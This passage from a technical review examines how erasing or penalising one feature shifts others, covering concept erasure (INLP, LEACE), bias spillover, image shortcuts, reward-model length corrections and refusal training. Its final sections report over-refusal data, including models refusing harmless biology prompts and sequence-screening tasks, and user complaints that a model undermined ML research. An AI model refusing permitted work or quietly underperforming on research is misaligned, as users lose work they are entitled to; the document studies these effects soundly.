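In their main INLP experiments, Kumar and colleagues keep the task classifier fixed after each projection. Ravfogel and colleagues instead retrain the last layer, which may recover task performance using the remaining dimensions. They also suggest training each probe on members of a single, randomly chosen profession. A probe trained only on nurses can't use the difference between nurses and surgeons to predict gender, so it should rely less on profession, although smaller differences among nurses might still be correlated with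 gender.

Another way to limit the damage is to project less often. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well and changed fewer words' nearest neighbours, though INLP did better on one test of biased associations. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a nonlinear probe so that repeated steps don't remove dimensions. But a nonlinear probe can also learn correlated features, and Kumar and colleagues expect any method that depends on a probe to fail in similar ways.

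### What least-squares erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023), whose title is short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the trained probe with a calculation. It proves that three conditions are equivalent:

- The representation has the same average for every value of the concept.
- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with the concept.
- No linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss.

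So it is enough to make the averages equal. Of all the linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that do this, LEACE finds the one with the smallest mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

Here W rescales the representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP does. To erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a probe could still detect some of the part-of-speech information afterward. When the researchers erased parts of speech from every layer of the larger model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method called SAL. Removing random directions instead had no measurable effect.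 Language models clearly use parts of speech, but more than half of the increase in loss from SAL was avoidable.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and holds exactly only on the data used to fit it. It also concerns averages over the whole population, and equalizing them can have side effects when the concept is correlated with something useful.

Suppose, in another invented example, that nurses have a profession number of 1 and surgeons −1, that women have a gender number of 1 and men −1, and that half of the people are women. Four fifths of the women are nurses and four fifths of the men are surgeons. Women then average (0.6, 1) and men (−0.6, −1). LEACE has to remove the difference in profession as well as the difference in gender, and its formula becomes

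(profession, gender) → (profession − 0.6 · gender, 0).

| | Share of people | Profession number before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurses | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Female surgeons | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Male surgeons | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

Women and men now both average zero. But anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the profession number. The two largest groups, female nurses and male surgeons, have also moved close together, so a classifier would often confuse them in noisier data. The same formula gives the two nurses from the earlier example profession numbers of −0.1 and 1.1, so a fixed classifier would again mistake the woman for a surgeon. Replacing the slanted probe with a better method therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the averages here can be equal only if the profession number compensates for the real correlation.

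He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a concept and a task are correlated, no representation can support linear predictions of the task while hiding the concept from linear probes both in the whole population and within each task group.

The conflict may help explain a result in the LEACE paper. The researchers removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also measured, for each profession, the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised it. The average gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, perhaps because the new classifier relied more on other cues correlated with gender.

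### Treated patients become harder to diagnose

He and colleagues measured the side effects of hiding a concept, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that a patient has had treatment. The two are strongly correlated. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

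The researchers measured performance by the chance that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. After LEACE, the score of a linear pneumothorax classifier fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Treated patients had been easier to diagnose than untreated ones but became harder, just as the female nurses moved towards the surgeons. The score of a small neural network fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the medical information was still there in a form that linear classifiers could not use.

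An attacker who knew the diagnosis could also still distinguish patients with a tube from those without one, with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the edit. An older method, which subtracts the overall average difference between the groups, made the tube easier for a neural network to detect within a diagnosis than it was in the unedited representations. The increase was between 0.066 and 0.142, depending on the model that produced the representations. The amount subtracted depends on each patient's tube status and includes the part of the difference that only reflects the diagnosis, so subtracting it can add information about the tube.

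He and colleagues propose equalising the averages within each diagnosis instead of over all patients. In the invented example, this would leave the profession number unchanged and replace the gender number with 0.6 times the profession number, so both nurses would end up at (0.5, 0.3). On the X-rays, this method restored the linear classifier's score to 0.865 and hid the tube about as well within each diagnosis (0.767). Its drawback is that the representation keeps the correlation, so anyone can guess from a pneumothorax that a tube is likely.

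On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the new method reduced the loss mainly for the strongly correlated pairs. Most of the pairs were weakly correlated, and the reduction over all pairs failed the significance test the researchers had chosen in advance.

### Reducing one social bias at a time

The correlated attribute in these experiments was useful, but when a developer suppresses one social bias in a language model, the correlated attributes may include other biases. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested this on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using four methods, only two of which remove a direction.

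| Method | What it changes | Runs in which the target stereotype became less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Activations in the second-to-last layer | 35.0% |
| Activation patching | Activations in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | The prompt, which asks for unbiased answers | 45.0% |
| BiasEdit | Weights in the second-to-last layer | 72.5% |

For the two projection methods, the researchers took pairs such as "He is" and "She is", computed the difference between their activations, and extracted the main direction of these differences. They targeted gender, profession, race and religion bias one at a time, which made 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 interventions. They tested each edited model on all four biases, which made 640 evaluations.

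The tests came from StereoSet, a benchmark in which a context sentence has three possible continuations. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it, and one is unrelated. The *stereotype score* (SS) is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotyped continuation a higher probability than the contradicting one, so 50 means no preference. The *language modelling score* (LMS) is the percentage in which at least one of the two meaningful continuations is more probable than the unrelated one. The main results use a combination of the two:

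ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of the interventions, or 33 of the 160. It worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 evaluations of other biases, or about 151. With a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce a significant worsening in only about 2.5%, so the interventions clearly did harm. But the harm was not always more stereotyping, because the combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. These invented scores illustrate the problem:

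| | LMS | SS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 60 | 72.0 |
| Less coherent, equally stereotyped | 80 | 60 | 64.0 |
| Less coherent and less stereotyped | 80 | 56 | 70.4 |

Averaged over all interventions, coherence, as measured by LMS, fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. Interventions against profession bias lowered the combined score for profession itself by 3.16 points on average. Chand and colleagues attribute this drop to damage to the models' basic language skills. But the separate stereotype scores show that some interventions reduced the target bias while increasing another.

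Many of the interventions also failed to reduce the bias they targeted. According to the rates in the first table, the target stereotype became less likely in only 78 of the 160 runs. In the other runs, a worse score elsewhere can't be a side effect of reducing the target bias. The projection methods may have failed partly because the researchers computed the direction from the last layer but subtracted it in earlier ones, where the same bias may lie along a different direction.

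Chand and colleagues found the largest changes, both good and bad, in the religion scores. They suggest that religion is especially entangled with other biases in the models. But the religion test also had only 78 examples, so a few changed answers could move its score a lot.

### Cases in which other biases also fell

Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned one small model on stereotyped sentences and another on sentences that reversed the stereotypes. While a larger model was writing, they adjusted its scores for each possible next token:

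new score = old score + α · (score from the reversed model − score from the stereotyped model).

They then checked whether training the small models on one kind of bias affected the others. In most cases, the stereotype scores for the other biases stayed the same or moved closer to 50. Gender was the exception, but the method had barely reduced gender bias even when they targeted it. They ran each experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

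In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to make the same predictions when only the gender or race in a sentence changed. They then used CrowS-Pairs to test five models, three English and two French, on seven kinds of bias that the training had not targeted. CrowS-Pairs compares a model's preference between two sentences that mention different groups, and 50 is again the ideal score. Of the 35 scores, 26 moved closer to 50 and nine moved away, and the average distance from 50 fell from 12.0 to 9.7 points. BERT's religion score fell from 71.39 to 43.81, but its age score rose from 55.23 to 63.22.

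If the biases share a common source, such as hostile text about many groups at once, their covariance is positive and suppressing one should reduce the others. Developers would welcome this co-suppression. However, the CrowS-Pairs results could also mean that the models became worse at telling sentences apart. That would also move their scores towards 50, and the benchmark has no unrelated sentence to reveal the problem. Lan and colleagues found almost no change on general language tasks, but they fine-tuned most of their models on those tasks before testing them, which could have repaired some of the damage.

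### Why the studies disagree

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. Chand and colleagues saw more loss of coherence in smaller models. But Tong and colleagues tested for spillover in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), and Lan and colleagues used BERT and similarly small models. If small size were the main cause, these two studies should have found the most harm.

The combined score explains part of it. Tong and colleagues based their claim about other biases on stereotype scores alone, which ignore coherence. But their method also improves the combined score, at least for the targeted bias. Applying the ICAT formula to their published results for two larger models and three biases gives a higher score in all six cases. For racial bias in Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the score rises from 66.6 to 85.8 because the loss of coherence was small compared with the reduction in stereotyping.

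Results also depend on the benchmark. Chand and colleagues tested whole sentences that followed a context, while Tong and colleagues tested single words within a sentence. Two measures can disagree even for the same model and intervention. When Tong and colleagues targeted racial bias in Llama 3.2 3B, the model's stereotype score improved from 63.88 to 51.42, but the difference between its next-word predictions for different groups nearly tripled. Lan and colleagues compared older methods and found that training GPT-2 on sentences with the groups swapped made its racial bias slightly worse on CrowS-Pairs but better on StereoSet.

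The most important difference between the studies is probably the method. Both studies with mostly good results trained models on many example sentences, whereas two of Chand and colleagues' methods removed a single direction and a third only changed the prompt. In their study, BiasEdit, the only method that learns from examples, produced the three largest improvements in other biases, although the LMS fell by more than 20% in one of these cases. BiasEdit's results also varied the most, so training on examples does not guarantee an improvement. A fair test would apply all these methods to the same models and report stereotyping and coherence separately. It would also remove random directions, as the LEACE experiments did, to show how much damage any edit of that size would cause.

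### Naming one attribute in an image prompt

Image generators show a similar effect when a prompt adds an attribute instead of suppressing one. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked the generator SDXL-Turbo for a "tennis player" and then specified the player's race.

| Prompt | Women |
|---|---|
| No race given | 50.94% |
| White | 56.28% |
| Black | 40.00% |
| East Asian | 35.31% |
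| South Asian | 21.88% |

The researchers suspect that the training data contained few pictures of South Asian women playing sports. They describe the gender balance for the other groups as unaffected, but their figures show clear drops for Black and East Asian players too.

This matters for developers who add race terms to prompts to make pictures more varied, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3. If a program added each of these four terms equally often, the pictures would be more balanced by race, but the share of women among the tennis players would fall from about 51% to 38%.

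Such methods can still be useful despite this effect. Luo and colleagues tested two prompt-based methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a fairness score that combines sex, race and age. The score rose from 86.64 to 89.18 with one method and to 93.44 with the other. A developer could avoid the problem with the tennis players by choosing race and gender together for each prompt, if the model can draw every combination.

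## When a model leans harder on the cues that are left

When a developer removes one cue from a model and keeps training it on the same task, the model often gives more weight to other cues that carry some of the same information. This is *substitution*, a form of amplification. It may have happened when researchers erased gender with LEACE and then refitted a profession classifier.

### The arithmetic of a missing cue

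Suppose that y = 2x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If a developer removes x₁ and refits the model by least squares, the coefficient on x₂ becomes

Cov(x₂, y) / Var(x₂) = 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 2.2.

Statisticians call this increase *omitted-variable bias*. If the original coefficients are b₁ and b₂ and the correlation is r, the remaining cue's new coefficient is b₂ + r·b₁. When b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 1, the new coefficient stays at 1 with no correlation and falls to −0.2 with a correlation of −0.6, so the remaining cue then counts in the opposite direction.

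Refitting makes the predictions more accurate as long as the correlation lasts. Raising the coefficient on x₂ from 1 to 2.2 cuts the mean squared error from 4 to 2.56. But if the two inputs are uncorrelated where people use the model, the refitted model's error is 5.44, while the error with a coefficient of 1 is still 4.

Whether substitution is harmful depends on why the developer removed x₁. If x₁ is a house's floor area, removed because many listings omit it, and x₂ is the number of rooms, a price model can reasonably give more weight to rooms. If x₁ is an applicant's ethnicity and x₂ is their neighbourhood, the extra weight on neighbourhood partly brings ethnicity back into the model. In the original model, the output rises by an average of 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 for each unit of x₁. Deleting x₁ without refitting reduces this to 0.6, and refitting raises it to 2.2 × 0.6 = 1.32. If x₁ is an exact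 linear function of the remaining inputs, refitting restores the original predictions.

### Cars, backgrounds and watermarks

The best-known experiments on substitution use image classifiers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) studies *shortcuts*, which are cues that predict the right label in the training data but not elsewhere. Its UrbanCars dataset was made by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding an object beside each car. The classifier must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley for an urban car or a forest road for a country car. Likewise, 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for an urban car or a cow for a country car. The two matches are independent, so both are missing in only 0.25% of the pictures.

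Ordinary training reached 97.6% accuracy on pictures where the background and object matched the car as often as in the training set. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost when the background, the object or both didn't match the car. A negative number means accuracy rose. Every method except ordinary training used labels for one shortcut to balance or separate the training pictures.

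| Method | Labelled shortcut | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| DI | Background | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| SUBG | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| DFR | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DI | Object | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
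| SUBG | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| DFR | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Every method reduced the loss for the labelled shortcut and increased it for the unlabelled one. With labels for both shortcuts, all four reduced both losses. However, SUBG, which discards pictures until the groups are equal in size, fell to 71.1% accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Methods that guess the shortcut labels had a similar problem. EIIL, for example, guesses them from the mistakes of a briefly trained network. Training that network for one epoch (one pass through the data) raised the loss for unusual objects to 24.7 points, while training it for two raised the loss for unusual backgrounds to 21.5 instead. After one epoch, the network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object only 60.6%, so a network stopped that early reveals mainly the background shortcut. After two epochs, both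 figures were about 71%.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. The researchers added a similar watermark to every test picture to make a test set called ImageNet-W. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network labelled many unrelated objects as cartons.

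They then retrained the network's last layer in ways meant to reduce its reliance on watermarks, texture or background. Training on pictures with altered textures made the network less dependent on texture, but the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures. Across all classes, the drop in accuracy caused by the watermark barely changed, from 25.4 to 25.9 points. The evidence that reducing reliance on one cue increases reliance on another is much weaker here than in UrbanCars.

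The paper's own solution, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture contains and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by 2.1 points with unusual backgrounds, 2.7 with unusual objects and 5.9 with both. On ImageNet, the method reduced reliance on all three shortcuts. A single final layer trained on all the altered pictures also beat ordinary training on every shortcut measure, though usually by less. Much of the benefit therefore came from addressing all the shortcuts at once. Both approaches require the developer to know the shortcuts in advance.

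### Losing a cue that happened to help

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) showed that a classifier's loss on pictures with unusual objects can grow even when the weight it gives objects stays the same. In UrbanCars, the background and the object are correlated only because both depend on the type of car, so they are independent once the type is fixed. A logistic regression then gives a cue that is right with probability ρ the weight ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)), whatever other cues are available. A cue that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94.

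Suppose that the car's shape indicates the right label in 90% of the training pictures, which gives it a weight of 2.20. The classifier adds the weights of the cues that point to the right label and subtracts the others, and it is correct if the total is positive. For pictures in which the shape points the right way, the totals are:

| Picture | All cues available | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
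| Usual background and object | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Unusual background only | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Unusual object only | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Both unusual | −3.7 | −0.7 |

After the background is removed, the classifier gets pictures wrong when only the object is unusual. The object's weight is still 2.94, but the background no longer offsets it. The lowest total has risen from −3.7 to −0.7. If the car's shape were more reliable than the object, removing the background alone would make all four totals positive.

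The UrbanCars results fit this explanation well. After DI or SUBG was used to balance the backgrounds, an unusual object lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount whether or not the background was also unusual, as expected if the classifier ignores the background. All eight label-based results also improved on ordinary training when both cues were unusual. CutMix, which pastes patches of training pictures into one another, is an exception. It raised the accuracy loss from 15.3 to 45.0 points for unusual backgrounds and from 69.2 to 86.5 when both cues were unusual, so it probably did make the classifier rely more on the background.

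Alavi tested the explanation on composites of real bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background during training lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was unusual from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures where only the background was unusual from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and to 98.2% with both randomised.

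A test with four artificial shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs gave larger effects. Removing a cue for the right answer while a cue for the wrong one remained lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. The theory also predicted no change in accuracy on pictures whose misleading cues had all been removed, but it fell by 8.5 points. The network often failed to recognise the animal itself and had been relying on the other shortcuts to get the right answer.

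In ordinary photographs, shortcuts may be correlated even within a class. Among country cars, for example, cows probably appear more often in fields than on forest roads. The omitted-variable calculation then applies, and removing the field can increase the weight on the cow. *MiMu* (2025) notes that the objects added to UrbanCars pictures have fixed positions and sizes, and uses natural pictures from ImageNet for its own training experiments. The model relied less on a background shortcut when a watermark shortcut was also present, which suggests that removing the watermark could make it rely more on the background. A researcher could measure this directly by swapping only the background in each picture and comparing how much the classifier's score changes before and after the watermark is removed.

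### Length and formatting in reward models

Reward models often favour long answers, which tend to contain more formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from a French website where users compare answers from two chatbots. It estimated the effect of bold text on the vote at +20.4% when the analysis included only formatting, and at +11.0% when the analysis also included length and features of the language. A reward model trained on such votes without access to length would therefore tend to overvalue bold text.

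Many corrections for length, however, don't retrain the reward model but subtract an estimated length effect from its scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the linear effect of one feature leaves the reward's estimated linear dependence on the others unchanged in the data used for the estimate. Other features can still change when a language model trains on the corrected scores. By the covariance formula for penalties, features that accompany long answers should become rarer, and those that accompany short answers should become more common.

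In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured several such features. They scored five answers to each prompt with a reward model, then trained the language model Gemma 2 9B to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. They used two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, each with and without two corrections for length. One correction subtracted a fixed penalty per character, and the other subtracted a curve fitted to the relationship between length and reward. The last column of the table shows how often the preferred answer had more exclamation marks, among the pairs in which the counts differed.

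| Scores used in training | Characters per answer | Bold markers | Exclamation marks | Preferred answer had more exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,323 | 14.8 | 0.42 | – |
| GRM | 1,538 | 21.2 | 0.50 | 67.6% |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 1,194 | 18.3 | 0.66 | 59.0% |
| GRM, fitted curve | 1,446 | 20.0 | 0.62 | 66.3% |
| FsfairX | 1,612 | 18.6 | 0.24 | 52.0% |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 1,346 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 48.7% |
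| FsfairX, fitted curve | 1,289 | 14.2 | 0.20 | 47.6% |

The study does not show the model shifting from length to formatting. Bold text increased when Gemma 2 trained on the uncorrected scores because the reward favours it. Correcting for length made bold text rarer with both reward models. Its density rose noticeably in only one of the four corrected runs, from 13.8 to 15.3 markers per 1,000 characters with GRM and the fixed penalty.

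Exclamation marks became more common after both corrections to GRM, but not after those to FsfairX. GRM's preference for them had weakened, so it had not shifted weight from length to exclamation marks. Its remaining preference could explain some of the increase over the original Gemma 2, but not why the corrected scores produced more exclamation marks than the uncorrected ones. Shorter answers may tend to contain more of them, or the difference may be due to chance. The test, MT-Bench, has 80 questions with one follow-up each, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer is only about 26 more exclamation marks over 160 answers.

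Shinoda and colleagues also tried their own method, which fixes the activations of units associated with any of five surface features, including length and exclamation marks. With GRM, exclamation marks stayed at 0.49 per answer. But answer length fell by less than 2%, so the result doesn't show that correcting several features together prevents side effects when length falls substantially.

### Overcorrection

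Correcting for length can also reverse a reward model's preference for elaborate answers. The benchmark RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers that differ in style. In its Easy part, the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard part, the worse one does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a single run in which a correction based only on length raised accuracy on the Hard part from 42.0% to 72.0% but lowered it on the Easy part from 87.6% to 46.3%. The corrected model favoured plainer answers, so any increase in its preference for formatting was too small to offset its new bias against length.

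Some widely used reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, with each correct answer written in a concise version (about 171 words) and a verbose one (about 477). An older model was more likely to prefer the correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, were less likely to prefer the correct answer when it was verbose. Their length bias has reversed rather than disappeared, which provides no evidence that they substituted other cues for length.

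### Shorter answers and overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a length penalty changes something other than style. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with a reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens from the reward. They used three penalty strengths, with four training runs for each.

| | Original model | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
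|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 62% |

The comparison with unpenalised training shows that the penalty caused the loss of accuracy on open questions. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy with the penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The rise in confidence is small but statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected training pressure from length to confidence. Reward models favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

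But training without the length penalty didn't raise the model's confidence at all, even though the reward model could still have rewarded confidence. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty could discourage it even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. Training another copy with only the length penalty, and no reward model, would help separate these explanations. If that copy's confidence rose just as much, the length penalty alone could explain the result.

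Lamparth and colleagues define "bias substitution" as a change in any other irrelevant feature, in either direction, when the true quality of the answers doesn't improve. The term therefore covers co-suppression as well as a shift towards another cue. In one of their mathematical examples, a feature that has a correlation of 0.5 with length becomes less common when length is no longer rewarded.

Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. If the same is true of a model in training, the covariance formula suggests that a length penalty should make such endorsements more common, so they are worth monitoring. In the experiment with Llama, the penalty had no significant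 effect on how often the model changed its answer when a user objected, but that is a different kind of agreement.

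## Refusal training and the beliefs a model expresses

Developers use refusal training to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Those requests share words and topics with harmless ones, so the model may also refuse questions that only look dangerous. Some researchers argue that refusal training also changes what models write about animals, ghosts and themselves.

### Refusing harmless questions

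Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests *over-refusal*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a program. Its wording resembles a question about killing a snake, so a model that has learned to refuse violent requests may refuse this one too.

Wrong labels caused part of the harm to African-American English, but *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models may still refuse harmless questions after training on correct labels. Suppose that 10% of the harmful requests in a training set contain the word "kill", compared with 0.5% of the harmless ones. A simple classifier that treats words as independent adds ln(10 / 0.5) = 3.0 to the log-odds of refusal whenever "kill" appears. For a question that would otherwise have log-odds of −5, this raises the log-odds to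 −2 and the chance of refusal from 0.7% to 12%. A more flexible classifier could learn that "process" cancels the effect of "kill", as in "kill a process", but only if the training set contains enough harmless questions with both words.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) looked for such cues in language models. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the openly harmful words from harmful training examples. For instance, "Write a detailed guide to stealing a car" would become "Write a detailed guide to". A model's activations were closer to those for the remaining text on harmless questions it refused than on harmless questions it answered.

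A single word in a prompt can have a large effect. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added an alarming word such as "bomb" to the end of a prompt and a neutral word such as "garden" to a copy of it, then compared the activations just before the model began its answer. They used 24 pairs of words and 96 prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model they studied most closely, 21 of the 24 alarming words pushed the activations in nearly the same direction. The cosine between a word's average effect and the average for all the words was between 0.82 and 0.96. The activations differed from word to word at the position of the added word, and the shared direction dominated only later, just before the answer.

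The researchers measured how far each of 71,583 words moved the model along this direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes moved it furthest. Adding the ten words with the largest effects to 20 harmless prompts that the model had almost never refused raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with adding neutral words. But in nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, and the word arguably did change the request, as when a cooking question ends in a slur.

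A second test avoids this problem by keeping the meaning the same. Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests that the models had refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. The refusal rate fell by between 3 and 28 percentage points in the eight models they tested. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

No fixed list of words can predict over-refusal. Researchers ranked the vocabulary twice, first with harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse and then with harmless prompts that it normally answered. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32. "Bomb" was in the 97th percentile of the first ranking and the 70th of the second.

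A model that relies on wording also answers some harmful requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. The model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the more plainly worded one. OpenAI had trained o3 to decide whether to refuse a request, which focuses it on the user's apparent intent.

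The same researchers compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They trained one to refuse and rewarded the other for answers that were both safe and helpful. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the second version was safer when the user's intent was ambiguous and about as safe otherwise. It was also more helpful, so a model can keep some of the helpfulness lost in refusal training without becoming less safe.

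### How often current models do it

The most recent Claude models rarely refuse harmless questions in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for prompts in seven languages and 16 sensitive subject areas. The company tested each model alone and with the instructions it adds on Claude.ai.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai |
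|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The website's instructions made all four models safer, and all four also refused more harmless requests. The increase in these refusals was small compared with the improvement in safety, at least on these prompts, which Anthropic chose to be clearly harmless or clearly harmful.

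Three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts written by real users, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Some of those prompts may have been harmful, so some refusals may have been correct. Beam had the lowest refusal rate of the three, although in another test it had complied less often with harmless requests related to harmful subjects. Its over-refusal therefore seems limited to subjects close to those its developers targeted.

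Biology is one such subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. These figures come from only 12 prompts, each repeated five times. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1% of all the benchmark's prompts in the same condition, so they avoided over-refusal by refusing almost nothing.

*BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for danger, a safety task. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of 100 harmless sequences and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 of the harmless sequences and 71 of the stand-ins, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. Sonnet 5's refusal rate on the harmless sequences was about 60 times its rate in Anthropic's test of the model alone.

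Some refusals may come from filters that a company runs separately from its model. Anthropic ran the tests in the table without these filters and acknowledges that the filters block some harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% for Claude Fable 5 on biology and cybersecurity questions. Without the filters, the model refused 0.01% of the harmless prompts in Anthropic's test. The filters probably explain most of that difference. They do not change the model's weights, so the refusals they cause are not evidence about refusal training.

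Limiting one skill in a model may also affect its performance on related tasks. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes complaints that Claude undermines machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. The limits could have affected other research tasks too, but individual complaints aren't enough to tell such effects from ordinary mistakes.

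### Animals, ghosts and the model itself

Companies train chatbots not to claim to be conscious, partly because such claims could reinforce a user's delusions. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether safety training also changes what models say about other minds. The study compares three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B) with versions of the same models whose refusal behaviour was disabled.

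The questions asked how much something has a mental quality, on a scale from 0 to 10. One example is "To what extent does a cheetah experience emotions?" The researchers asked each version every question 100 times. They also had answers from 500 people in the United States to the questions about chatbots, technology, nature and animals.

| Subject | Original models | Refusal disabled | People |
|---|---|---|---|
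| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Nature (trees, the ocean) | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | – |

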